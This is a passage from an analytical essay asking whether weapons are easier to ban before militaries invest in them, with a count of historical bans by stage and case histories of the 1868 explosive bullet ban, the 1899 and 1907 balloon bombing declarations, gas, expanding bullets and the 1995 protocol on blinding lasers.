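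| Law | No separate factor | Narrow, clear bans work better; an earlier rule on the weapon may help |

Only two of the fourteen criteria, novelty and deployment, deal directly with timing, and both are from Watts. In his account, wide deployment makes regulation harder, but newness alone doesn't make it easy. States tried to regulate aerial bombing when it was new but resisted regulating submarines at the same stage. Watts's criteria don't support the inference, which campaigners often make, that early bans must be easy because late ones are hard.

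Timing also matters indirectly in Crootof's list, because a weapon usually has to be used before anyone can demonstrate its utility. A government that waits for proof of utility may find a ban less attractive once it has that proof. Both scholars treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor, which fits the rival explanation. But they drew their criteria from past cases, so those cases aren't an independent test of the criteria.

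Scharre and Lamberth combine many of these factors into two. A ban's desirability depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value, and its feasibility depends on whether states can agree a clear rule, obey it and check that others do. They find that newness makes a ban easier because, as already described, states give up nothing they depend on, but that it also creates difficulties for both desirability and feasibility.

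A government can't judge whether banning a weapon is desirable if it knows neither the weapon's value nor its horror. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. An early ban is also less feasible in one respect, because negotiators have to guess what form the weapon will take. Those who banned landmines and cluster munitions could write detailed definitions because the weapons already existed. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise early negotiators to ban a purpose, such as blinding people permanently, and to avoid technical details that may soon be out of date.

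### Counting the cases by stage

Scharre and Lamberth list attempts at arms control from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. For each attempt they give the year, the type of rule and whether it succeeded, but not how far the weapon had spread. Adding that information allows a rough comparison of early and late bans.

The list has 44 rows, of which 37 date from 1868 or later. Twenty-four of those 37 describe bans or attempted bans. The other 13 cover numerical limits, rules on use, test restrictions, export controls and unwritten restraint. Twenty-one of the 24 bans require states that hold a particular weapon to give it up. The three exceptions are the general rule against weapons that cause needless injury, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the Australia Group's controls on chemical and biological exports.

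The outcomes in the table below are shortened from Scharre and Lamberth, and the stages are judgements added here. "Early" means before wide military use, and "late" means after wide production or use. "New place" means the weapons existed but few or none were in the area the ban covered. A question mark shows a doubtful case.

| Ban | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small exploding bullets, 1868 | Early | Held in spirit |
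| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Early? | Held in war |
| Gas in projectiles, 1899 | Early | Failed |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Early | Short-lived |
| Bombing undefended cities, 1907 | Early | Failed |
| Environmental modification, 1976 | Early? | Held |
| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | Early | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Early | Held |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | New place | Held |
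| Weapons of mass destruction in space, 1967 | New place | Held |
| Weapons on the moon, 1967 | New place | Held |
| Nuclear weapons in regional zones, 1967–1996 | New place | Held |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | New place | Held |
| Use of gas and germ weapons, 1925 | Late | Largely held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Late? | Mostly held |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Late | Held, then collapsed |
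| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Late | Mostly held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Late | Mostly held |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Late | Mostly held |
| Poison, 1899 and 1907 | Unclear | Held |
| Submarines, 1899 and 1921–22 | Unclear | Never ratified |

Five of the eight early bans held, as did all five bans on taking weapons to a new place. Five of the six late bans held. If the new-place bans count as early, the early total is ten out of thirteen, or 77%, against 83% for late bans. On this count, early bans were no more likely to hold than late ones.

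But the doubtful cases could change the result:

- British forces had already used expanding bullets by 1899, and the United States had already seeded clouds.
- Several states had built biological weapons by 1972, but armies had rarely used them.
- Poison was an ancient weapon with an equally ancient taboo, so neither label fits it well.
- The submarine entry combines a proposal from before the First World War with one from after it.
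- Nuclear weapons were already in service when states banned them from the seabed, so a strict reader could call that ban late.

Recoding a few cases reverses whether early or late bans held more often, so the comparison can't settle the argument. One reasonable coding counts the new-place bans, biological weapons and poison as early, and the submarine proposals as late. Under that coding, twelve of fifteen early bans held, compared with four of six late ones. Another counts expanding bullets, environmental modification, poison and all the new-place bans as late, and the submarine proposals as early. Under this one, only three of seven early bans held, compared with thirteen of fourteen late ones.

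The date of a ban also matters. The three early bans that failed or lapsed date from 1899 and 1907, and the world wars tested them severely. Most of the late bans date from after 1970 and have never faced a war between great powers. Among bans since 1945, all eight early and new-place bans held, as did four of the five late ones. This slightly favours early action, but the numbers are tiny.

Military usefulness explains the pattern at least as well as timing does. The early bans that broke down covered gas and attack from the air, which armed forces found valuable. Several of the lasting bans covered things with little apparent military value, such as bases on the moon or bullets that leave glass in the body.

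Success in this table means restraint, so Scharre and Lamberth call the landmine and cluster munitions treaties generally successful even though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Their verdicts date from 2022, when they described the series of limits on strategic nuclear weapons as successful. New START, the last of those limits, has since expired.

Japan, which is outside the count, is an example of late restraint. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa government unified Japan, it ordered gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607, controlled orders for guns, and from 1609 paid the gunsmiths salaries whether or not they made any. Production fell to a few hundred guns a year and stayed low for about 250 years.

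The government had a monopoly on force and compensated the producers, which removed much of the resistance that usually makes late bans hard. But this was one country's policy, and it worked while no outside power threatened Japan. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal guns were more than 200 years old, and the country soon began to modernise its forces. Rival states considering a ban today don't have the isolation that made the policy possible.

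### What the counts leave out

Almost every entry in the table is an agreement that states reached. The table therefore provides some evidence about which agreements lasted, but very little about adoption, where the timing claim should be strongest.

Counting only the bans that governments agreed to can mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments made 20 serious proposals for early bans and 60 for late ones, and that these produced the eight early and six late bans in the table, leaving aside the new-place bans. Five bans in each group held. Late bans did better as a share of agreements, at 83% against 63%, but early bans did three times better as a share of proposals, at 25% against about 8%.

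Late bans may look reliable because states only agree to the ones they expect to keep. A government that depends on a weapon can block the talks or stay outside the treaty, so states make fewer late promises that they would go on to break. Early bans may include more promises from governments that didn't yet know what they were giving up, and some of those governments break their promises when the weapon proves valuable. Early bans can therefore be easier to adopt and still fail more often.

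Scharre and Lamberth's table also omits some late failures, such as the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. It leaves out the many ordinary weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban while they were new. A full test would have to count those weapons as cases where the early opportunity passed without an agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe's data include failures, such as the talks on anti-satellite weapons, but cover only weapons that saw operational use. They omit any weapon that states gave up at the prototype stage, even though such a weapon could be the clearest success for an early ban. Vaynman and Volpe also left out bayonets and other edged weapons because these had little effect on modern military power. That excludes some of the low-value weapons that matter most to the rival explanation.

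Canfil's data on early agreements may fill part of this gap, but a list of agreements cannot show how often early action works. To measure that, researchers would have to list weapons at the prototype stage and follow each one, whether or not anyone proposed a ban. Secrecy makes such a list hard to compile, because governments have little reason to publicise weapons they considered and dropped.

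## Case histories: explosive bullets, balloons and gas

Conference records can fill some of these gaps, because delegates who opposed a ban often explained what they wanted to keep. Sarah Percy and Neil Renic used this history in *A Matter of Time* (2025), a study of attempts to regulate weapons that did not yet exist or had rarely been used in battle. They compared the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the rules on bombing from the air that began in 1899, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They chose these cases because they differ in period, kind of weapon and reputation for success.

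All three attempts began early, so the study cannot show whether early bans are easier than late ones. Renic's wider project, which covered six cases according to an Oxford University notice, was better suited to the comparison with later rules that this would require. Percy and Renic also knew how each attempt had turned out when they chose it, so nobody can use their cases to estimate how often early bans succeed, though a single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens.

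### Explosive bullets, 1868

In the 1860s Russia developed a bullet that exploded on hard targets, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer version also exploded on soft targets. The expanding gas and casing fragments caused devastating wounds in a human body. The Russian government offered to renounce the bullet if other states did the same, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg to agree on a ban.

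Percy and Renic think Russia may have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullet. Memories of the Crimean War, in which they put Russian casualties at 256,000, may also have played a part. Small arms had changed very quickly since the 1840s, so Russia was, in the terms of Canfil's model, a leader with good reason to doubt that its lead would last. It had invested in a design, but no army yet depended on the bullet.

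The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that excluded the artillery shells armies already relied on. Britain counted on better technology to make up for its small army, both in Europe and in its empire. It secured a clause that applied the ban only to wars between the signatories, which left British forces free to use explosive bullets in colonial wars. Britain did not yet depend on these bullets, but a government that expects to need a weapon may protect it much as it would one it had already invested in.

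The ban was also easier to negotiate than many early bans because the weapon already existed, so delegates knew what form it took and what it did to people. Governments only had to convince one another, not a sceptical public.

The rival explanation only partly fits this case. The legal scholar Detlev Vagts, whom Percy and Renic quote, thought that explosive bullets had some military use. But soldiers could already disable an enemy with an ordinary bullet, so explosive ones probably added little. The case shows that states can give up a weapon of some value while it is new, but not that they would have given up one they thought they needed. Percy and Renic report that the ban has gone mostly unchallenged since.

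### The balloon ban of 1899

Russia also proposed the next early ban, on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, at the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. The legal scholar M. W. Royse studied the records of that conference and its successor for *Aerial Bombardment* (1928). He found that the delegates refused to freeze their forces or military budgets but accepted the balloon ban without debate in the full conference.

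The balloons of the time were nearly useless for bombing because they drifted with the wind. Austria sent small balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, but most accounts say the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. William Crozier, the American military delegate, told the conference that it had avoided restrictions wherever they would make weapons less effective.

A sub-commission first voted for a permanent ban. Crozier objected that the delegates had no experience of the weapon they wanted to prohibit forever, and proposed a five-year ban instead. He argued that a steerable airship might one day strike decisive points and so confine the destruction to them. France and Britain supported him. The Russian delegate wanted at least ten years but accepted five for the sake of unanimity.

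Several countries had reason to preserve the option of using aircraft in war. The Brazilian inventor Alberto Santos-Dumont was flying small motor-driven airships in France, Count Zeppelin was building a much larger one in Germany, and the United States had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop a flying machine. Russia's own airship projects had failed. Royse suspected that Russia wanted to ban a weapon it seemed unable to build but other countries might soon have.

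This history fits poorly with the "viability window", the idea in Renic's 2019 post that a ban is most achievable when people expect a working weapon soon. In 1899 the prospect of a working airship made the military powers shorten the ban. They gave up a weapon that did not work and kept the right to use a better one as soon as it arrived. Like the state in the earlier example that can test a weapon before building it, they valued the chance to wait more than a permanent ban.

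The ban took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Russia and Japan were both parties when they went to war in 1904. Neither bombed the other from the air, but both used only tethered observation balloons, so they had no practical means of breaking the rule.

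### Why the leading air powers opposed renewal

By the time the second Hague conference opened in June 1907, France had an airship industry. The French army had two airships in service, a third nearly finished and a fourth under construction. Its main supplier, the Lebaudy works, built only for the army. France was training crews and preparing hangars on the roads to the German border, and its trials in 1905 had shown that bombing from an airship was feasible. The War Ministry had asked for 300,000 francs to build its third airship and received 650,000, enough for a fourth as well. Germany was catching up fast, and its third Zeppelin had first flown in October 1906.

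Belgium proposed renewing the ban, and Britain proposed extending it until the end of a third peace conference. A majority agreed, but France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Russia voted against. In this table, the descriptions of each country's airships come from Royse, and the signatures and ratifications come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907).

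| Power | Airships in 1907 | The 1907 ban |
|---|---|---|
| France | Two in service, two on the way | Did not sign |
| Germany | Building several types | Did not sign |
| Italy | No production of its own | Did not sign |
| Russia | Its own experiments had failed | Did not sign |
| Japan | No production of its own | Did not sign |
| Britain | One experimental airship of little value | Signed and ratified |
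| United States | None, and no programme | Signed and ratified |

Percy and Renic follow the lawyer Arthur Kuhn, who argued in *The Beginnings of an Aërial Law* (1910) that France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal mainly because of the progress each had made in aeronautics. This is the clearest case so far of investment ending the chance for a ban. France accepted a temporary ban when it had nothing to lose, but refused to renew it eight years later, when it had factories, crews and airships. Germany said it would accept renewal if all the great powers did, but the German jurist Christian Meurer regarded this as a polite refusal.

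Kuhn's explanation fits France and Germany better than it fits Italy and Russia. Royse found that only France and Germany were producing airships in 1907, so Italy had less to protect than Kuhn implied. Russia had proposed the original ban and now opposed renewing it, even though its own airships had failed. Russia and Italy preferred a narrower rule that protected undefended towns. They may have hoped to buy or copy the new airships. If so, future military value would explain their position better than past spending.

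Britain moved in the opposite direction. It had refused to ratify the 1899 ban, and that year Lord Wolseley, one of its senior soldiers, urged the army to explore dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 Britain feared that aircraft could fly over the navy that protected it, and it supported renewing the ban. Many smaller states did too, since they would struggle to pay for another arms race. Percy and Renic conclude that a weapon's expected value can help an early ban as well as hinder it, because states that stand to lose from the weapon will want to suppress it.

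The amount of investment therefore matters less than who has made it. If every major power had been as far behind as Britain, they might all have preferred a ban. The case also doesn't separate the effect of investment from that of military utility, because the French money that paid for a fleet also turned a useless weapon into a promising one. France had rejected a permanent ban before it had a fleet, and the opportunity that closed in 1907 was for another temporary ban.

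This history comes closer than most to showing how the same governments treated the same ban before and after they invested. The comparison is imperfect because delegates in 1899 were mainly giving up drifting balloons, while in 1907 they would have been giving up steerable airships.

The 1907 declaration was therefore adopted, but the main holders of the weapons did not join it. It applied only to wars in which all the belligerents were parties, so it had no force in the First World War. Because the third conference never met, the declaration has never formally ended. Ethiopia joined in August 1935, two months before Italy, which had never signed, invaded the country and bombed it from the air.

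The 1907 conference did agree one wider rule, which forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means" and so brought aircraft under the existing law on bombardment. This rule suited the airship powers because it let them keep their fleets and bomb defended places. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, during a war with Turkey, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had raided enemy cities.

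Governments then asked a commission of jurists to draft new rules. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, completed in 1923, would have banned bombing to terrorise civilians or destroy private property with no military character. By then every major air force had bombers and had used them, and the governments never adopted the rules.

### Gas, 1899 and 1915

Gas, which is not one of Percy and Renic's three cases, is a harder test for early bans than balloons. The 1899 conference prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such shells, so no government had to close a factory or retrain its troops. The political scientist Richard Price argues that the ban was easier to agree on because delegates assumed their forces did not need gas.

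Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval strategist who spoke for the United States, objected that nobody could yet prove that gas shells were inhumane or needlessly cruel. His objection was an example of the missing-information half of the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described eighty years later. The United States did not sign, but France and Germany did.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Britain used gas from cylinders that September. The declaration did not mention cylinders, but this loophole can't fully explain its failure, because both sides later broke the rule they had agreed to by firing gas shells.

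The early ban on gas was easy to adopt, and most of the major powers joined it, but it didn't make gas less tempting in a desperate war or stop armies from using it. Chlorine was already an ordinary industrial chemical, so an army stuck in the trenches could turn to gas quickly, without years of investment in a special weapon.

Mahan's demand for proof would have meant waiting until gas had killed soldiers. But the ban he opposed did not prevent such deaths. States prohibited gas warfare again in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, after seeing its effects.

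### Expanding bullets

By contrast, Britain was already making and using expanding bullets when other states proposed a ban. British soldiers had complained that their new rifle's small bullets often wounded attackers without stopping them. In the late 1890s the munitions works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began producing a bullet that expanded on entering the body and did much more damage.

At The Hague in 1899 the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, opposed a ban on expanding bullets, arguing that a wounded European would stop fighting but a "savage" would keep coming. Other delegations supported the ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain, and British commentators complained that rivals wanted to take away a useful weapon. The conference adopted the ban over Britain's objections. Britain accepted it in 1907 because the bullets were damaging its reputation, although some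 in the military still wanted to keep them.

Britain therefore accepted the ban within eight years, despite having a production line, trained users and an established colonial practice. This counts against the strong version of the timing claim, that investment makes a ban nearly impossible. But Britain's investment was unusually easy to reverse. The army could keep its rifles and its soldiers' training and issue different bullets, whereas France in 1907 would have had to find another use for an airship fleet. The declaration also applied only to wars between its parties, so Britain formally gave up little in the colonial wars where it had wanted to use the bullets.

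Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisals, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in battle. Britain's decision came in peacetime, so it doesn't refute this, but it does suggest that disapproval can persuade a government to join a ban, even if something else is needed to make its army comply in war.

Royse used expanding bullets to support a blunt version of the rival explanation. He claimed that no state in modern times had voluntarily accepted limits on an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and he listed the soft-nosed bullet among the ineffective weapons that conferences had been able to ban. But Britain, which wanted to keep the bullet, had insisted that it was effective. The case therefore counts against Royse's claim if effectiveness is judged by what armies said before the negotiations rather than with hindsight.

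### Whether failed rules help later ones

Percy and Renic think people are too quick to call early rules failures. They propose judging each rule by whether it controlled the weapon and, separately, by whether later negotiators built on it. They argue that a weapon rarely stops being a subject of legal regulation once it has become one.

Percy and Renic's best evidence comes from bullets. In 1898, critics in the British Parliament accused the government of ignoring the spirit of the 1868 declaration. The government replied that its bullets did not explode, but it found the charge about the declaration's spirit harder to answer. At The Hague a year later, the president of the commission examining the bullets pointed out that the proposed wording resembled wording Britain had approved in 1868. The 1868 declaration did not cover the new bullets, but opponents still used it to get them banned.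 Percy and Renic trace the 1980 ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect to the same line of law.

The evidence from bombing is weaker. France justified its first large raid on German factories in 1915 by pointing out that they made poison gas, which suggests it felt a need to explain itself. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. A Tokyo court treated the rules as customary law in 1963, when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But governments did not agree on treaty rules for air attacks against targets on land until 1977. By then they had seen many cities destroyed, and they might have written such rules even without an earlier text.

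Price argues that the rule against gas survived the First World War because states had already agreed to a ban in 1899. But the war left many soldiers with a horror of gas, which could have led to a new ban even without the earlier one.

Percy and Renic's argument is also hard to prove wrong. An early rule counts as a success if it holds, and as a foundation if it fails and a stronger rule follows. If no stronger rule has followed yet, one still might. They accept that early action guarantees nothing and that legal restraints can decay, as nuclear arms control has, but they do not say when a rule with no successor would count as a failure.

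Researchers could test the argument by comparing weapons that had a failed early rule with similar weapons that had none, to see which group came under effective law sooner. Landmines are an obvious comparison, because most states banned them in 1997 without an early ban to build on. Researchers could also check whether later negotiators used the earlier text, as they did with bullets, or reached a similar result independently.

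Early wording can also help those who want to avoid a rule, as it did with gas. A rule protecting undefended towns implies that defended towns are fair targets. In 1928 Royse concluded that the limits of existing machines kept civilians safe, and he predicted that states would bomb cities to break an enemy's morale. Even if Percy and Renic are right about the long run, the early bombing rules did little for people in the cities bombed during the Second World War.

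## Case history: the 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on lasers that permanently blind people, the third of Percy and Renic's cases, appears to have held, while the early bans on gas shells and balloon bombing failed or lapsed. Human Rights Watch has since offered the laser ban as a model for other early bans.

A laser needs little power to blind someone. The eye focuses the beam onto the retina and concentrates it by a factor of 100,000 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light, and doctors can't repair the damage. By the 1990s armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets for guided weapons. These lasers could also blind people, so a ban had to distinguish blinding weapons from equipment that worked in much the same way.

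### Nearly a decade of disbelief

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin (1995) in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, an article for a laser industry magazine. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, described a 1986 attempt in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal, but a few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

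The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Experts at the first discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons in quantity, and those at the second studied the weapons' technical and medical effects. Those at the third compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, replied that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. A soldier blinded by a laser might therefore otherwise have had a wound that healed. Peters attended the 1995 negotiations for Human Rights Watch, so she was not neutral.

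The last meeting, in April 1991, brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, who attended in a personal capacity, and several of the earlier experts. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

In 1993 France requested a review conference so that states could tighten the CCW's rules on landmines. This created an opportunity to add a protocol on blinding lasers, but Sweden had to press hard to leave room for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke on lasers supported a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995 the ban had 25 supporters, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Since the conference was likely to decide by consensus, American opposition alone could have blocked the protocol.

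### How much had states invested?

American companies received their first contracts for laser weapons in 1975 and 1976. By 1995, according to some estimates that Human Rights Watch cited, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. It had abandoned two programmes, in 1983 and 1986, and five other systems existed as prototypes. The army sent two of these, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them. Arkin reported that commanders worried about the dangers and the lack of any policy on their use.

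The most advanced American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which would be mounted on an M16 rifle. The army said it could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). On 31 August 1995 Lockheed Sanders won a $16.8 million contract to make 50 working units and 25 low-power training units. The army planned to buy about 2,500 units at $85,000 to $100,000 each, as part of a $275 million programme. Arkin gives lower figures of $12 million for 20 units and $250 million for the whole programme.

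On either account, the first order covered no more than about 2% of the weapons the army wanted. Human Rights Watch reported that the first field tests had failed because the system was too heavy, and that the Pentagon planned another review in early 1997 before full production.

Few people had been trained to use laser weapons. More than fifty navy commandos and marine snipers qualified to operate experimental lasers during the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia in early 1995, but their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle people with them. In July 1995 an army official told Human Rights Watch that tactics and doctrine for laser weapons were still in "the planning stages". The Marine Corps wanted a laser weapon of its own, but ranked it fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat.

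The Chinese state-owned arms company Norinco already had a laser weapon for sale. In spring 1995 it exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet advertising the weapon's ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Norinco claimed the ZM-87 could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone using a magnifying sight at up to five kilometres. The weapon weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod.

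In the early 1980s Britain fitted warships with a laser meant to dazzle attacking pilots, and it later withdrew the device. Doswald-Beck called this the only blinding laser that any state had deployed.

The United States had spent a lot of money by 1995, but no army is known to have made its plans depend on blinding lasers.

### How the products helped the campaign

Doswald-Beck thought the American and Chinese products helped the campaign, although they seemed to be bad news for it. Many ministries had assumed that blinding lasers were far off or impossible. The products ended that belief and suggested that the weapons would soon spread beyond a few rich armies.

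The number of countries that had declared support for a ban rose from 25 in January 1995 to 37 that September, when the negotiating committee first met in Vienna. But the first 25 had declared their support before Norinco displayed its laser, so earlier campaigning must also have mattered. The ICRC had no photographs of people blinded by the new weapons, so the cover of its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

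The most important change came in Washington. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the problems a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In February President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiations on lasers could distract from landmines. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes in May, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind.

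Perry announced a new policy on 1 September, the day after the army awarded the LCMS contract. It prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" in people without optical aids, and supported negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had worded the policy to protect the LCMS, which the army described as a weapon against optical equipment. But on 5 October, while the Vienna conference was still meeting, the Pentagon ordered the army to end the programme, and it announced the cancellation a week later.

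The United States therefore gave up its most advanced blinding laser five weeks after ordering it. Perry had found that few senior officers thought blinding was useful. His deputy undersecretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

Fear of other countries' lasers also influenced the decision. A Pentagon spokesman described it as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The Marine Corps had warned that enemy lasers could make it unsafe for marines to use binoculars or even look towards the enemy. Like Britain with airships in 1907, the United States stood to lose if others adopted the weapon.

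### What the protocol prohibits

Delegates agreed on the text between 26 September and 5 October, and the conference adopted it as Protocol IV of the CCW on 13 October 1995.

| Activity | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon if one of its intended combat functions is to blind the naked eye permanently | Prohibited |
| Transferring such a weapon to another state or group | Prohibited |
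| Developing, making or storing such a weapon | Not prohibited |
| Using a laser designed only to dazzle people temporarily | Not prohibited |
| Using lasers to measure distance or mark targets | Allowed, but states must take feasible precautions against blinding people |
| Blinding someone accidentally during legitimate use | Not covered by the prohibition |
| Using lasers against optical equipment | Allowed, but lawyers dispute what this covers |

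The protocol treats an eye with glasses or contact lenses as a naked eye. It covers any incurable loss of sight that is seriously disabling, even if the loss is partial.

The ICRC wanted a broader rule prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers becoming victims. The negotiators avoided the issue in the final text by requiring states to train their forces and take precautions. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, but four others objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

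The exception for optical equipment is the most disputed part of the protocol. A laser can disable an electronic sensor without hurting anyone, but aiming one at ordinary binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding is deliberate, so the exception for "incidental or collateral" effects doesn't cover it. Arkin thought the protocol, read literally, protected only the naked eye.

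The exceptions mostly protected lasers that armies already relied on. The Pentagon called its existing lasers "absolutely vital", and Britain said a stricter rule would force it to restrict the normal use of such lasers and make other weapons less accurate. In the same negotiation, states agreed to give up a laser they had not adopted while insisting on keeping those already in use. This fits the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militaries invest in them, although the lasers they kept were also far more useful, which may explain some of the difference.

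### Compliance and disputed incidents

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. An ICRC press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle, but the 1899 ban on gas shells also came before their use in battle. Many states have joined the protocol, including the two with the best-known blinding laser weapons, China in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

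Restraint began before the protocol became law. Doswald-Beck reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale. The United States cancelled the LCMS, even though army lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it. In a legal memorandum of November 1995, the army claimed that the protocol prohibited only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected this interpretation in May 1996, after members of Congress complained. The protocol allows states to develop blinding lasers, but Perry added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use.

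Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no party had violated the ban and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, from the same month, claimed that nobody had even produced them, which is true only if prototypes don't count.

It is hard to be sure whether blinding lasers have been used in war, because a rangefinder and a weapon can cause the same injury. During the Gulf War, an American soldier looking at an Iraqi bunker through a laser rangefinder saw a red flash and lost the sight in his left eye. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995). Military doctors found injuries consistent with laser burns, but these could not show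 whether the Iraqis had meant to blind him. American military intelligence also thought lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, perhaps deliberately, and suspected tank rangefinders among other devices.

More recent accusations are also hard to judge. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. China rejected both accusations. Neither incident clearly fell under the protocol, because neither involved permanent blindness or took place in an armed conflict.

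### Is the ban a good precedent?

*Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, presented the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof replied that the laser ban had succeeded for reasons that would not apply to autonomous weapons.

Their first disagreement is over military utility, one of Crootof's criteria. Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare". Its 1995 report had explained that a soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether it had hit anyone, and that lasers would add little to new guided weapons in a major battle. Military opinion had been more favourable in the early 1980s, when American studies called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers".

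Human Rights Watch responded that the revolutionary potential of autonomous weapons makes a ban on them more urgent. Crootof has the better argument on this point, because urgency doesn't explain why states would agree to give up a more useful weapon.

She also argued that states had substitutes. Temporary dazzlers, such as those American forces later used in Iraq, can often do the same job as permanently blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's 1995 report cast doubt on this distinction, because a beam that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. It quoted two laser specialists who thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without causing permanent damage. Armies gave up little under the ban whether or not the specialists were right. If they were, dazzlers are less humane than they seem, and states that kept them gave up even less.

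The two sides agree most closely about the ban's scope. Crootof thought states accepted the ban partly because they knew exactly which capability they were giving up. She called the result "morally bizarre", since a state may use a laser to kill soldiers but not one designed to blind them. Human Rights Watch found the narrow scope reassuring because laser-guided weapons and laser eye surgery continued to advance after the ban. They disagreed about whether autonomous weapons, which are a broad class rather than a single type of device, could be defined as clearly.

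Human Rights Watch's argument about proliferation applies more widely. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would be the only ones with blinding lasers for at most 20 or 30 years. A state that expects to lose its lead in a weapon has the reason Canfil described for accepting an early ban, even if the weapon works well.

### How much timing explains

The ban became easier to agree on as investment grew, which contradicts the simple idea that a ban is most likely when investment is lowest. In 1986 the LCMS contract was nine years away and most governments ignored the proposal, but in 1995, with one laser on sale and another on order, they accepted a ban. This history fits Renic's "viability window" much better, because governments acted once they believed the weapon was a real prospect but before armies relied on it.

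The Cold War also ended during those nine years, which reduced the threat from Soviet lasers, and guided weapons improved. Demand for new landmine rules led to a conference at which states could adopt a protocol on blinding lasers. The same governments, negotiating under the same rules, failed to agree on landmines in Vienna. Armies had used landmines for decades, so the contrast supports the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militaries invest in them, but many armies also considered landmines more useful than blinding lasers.

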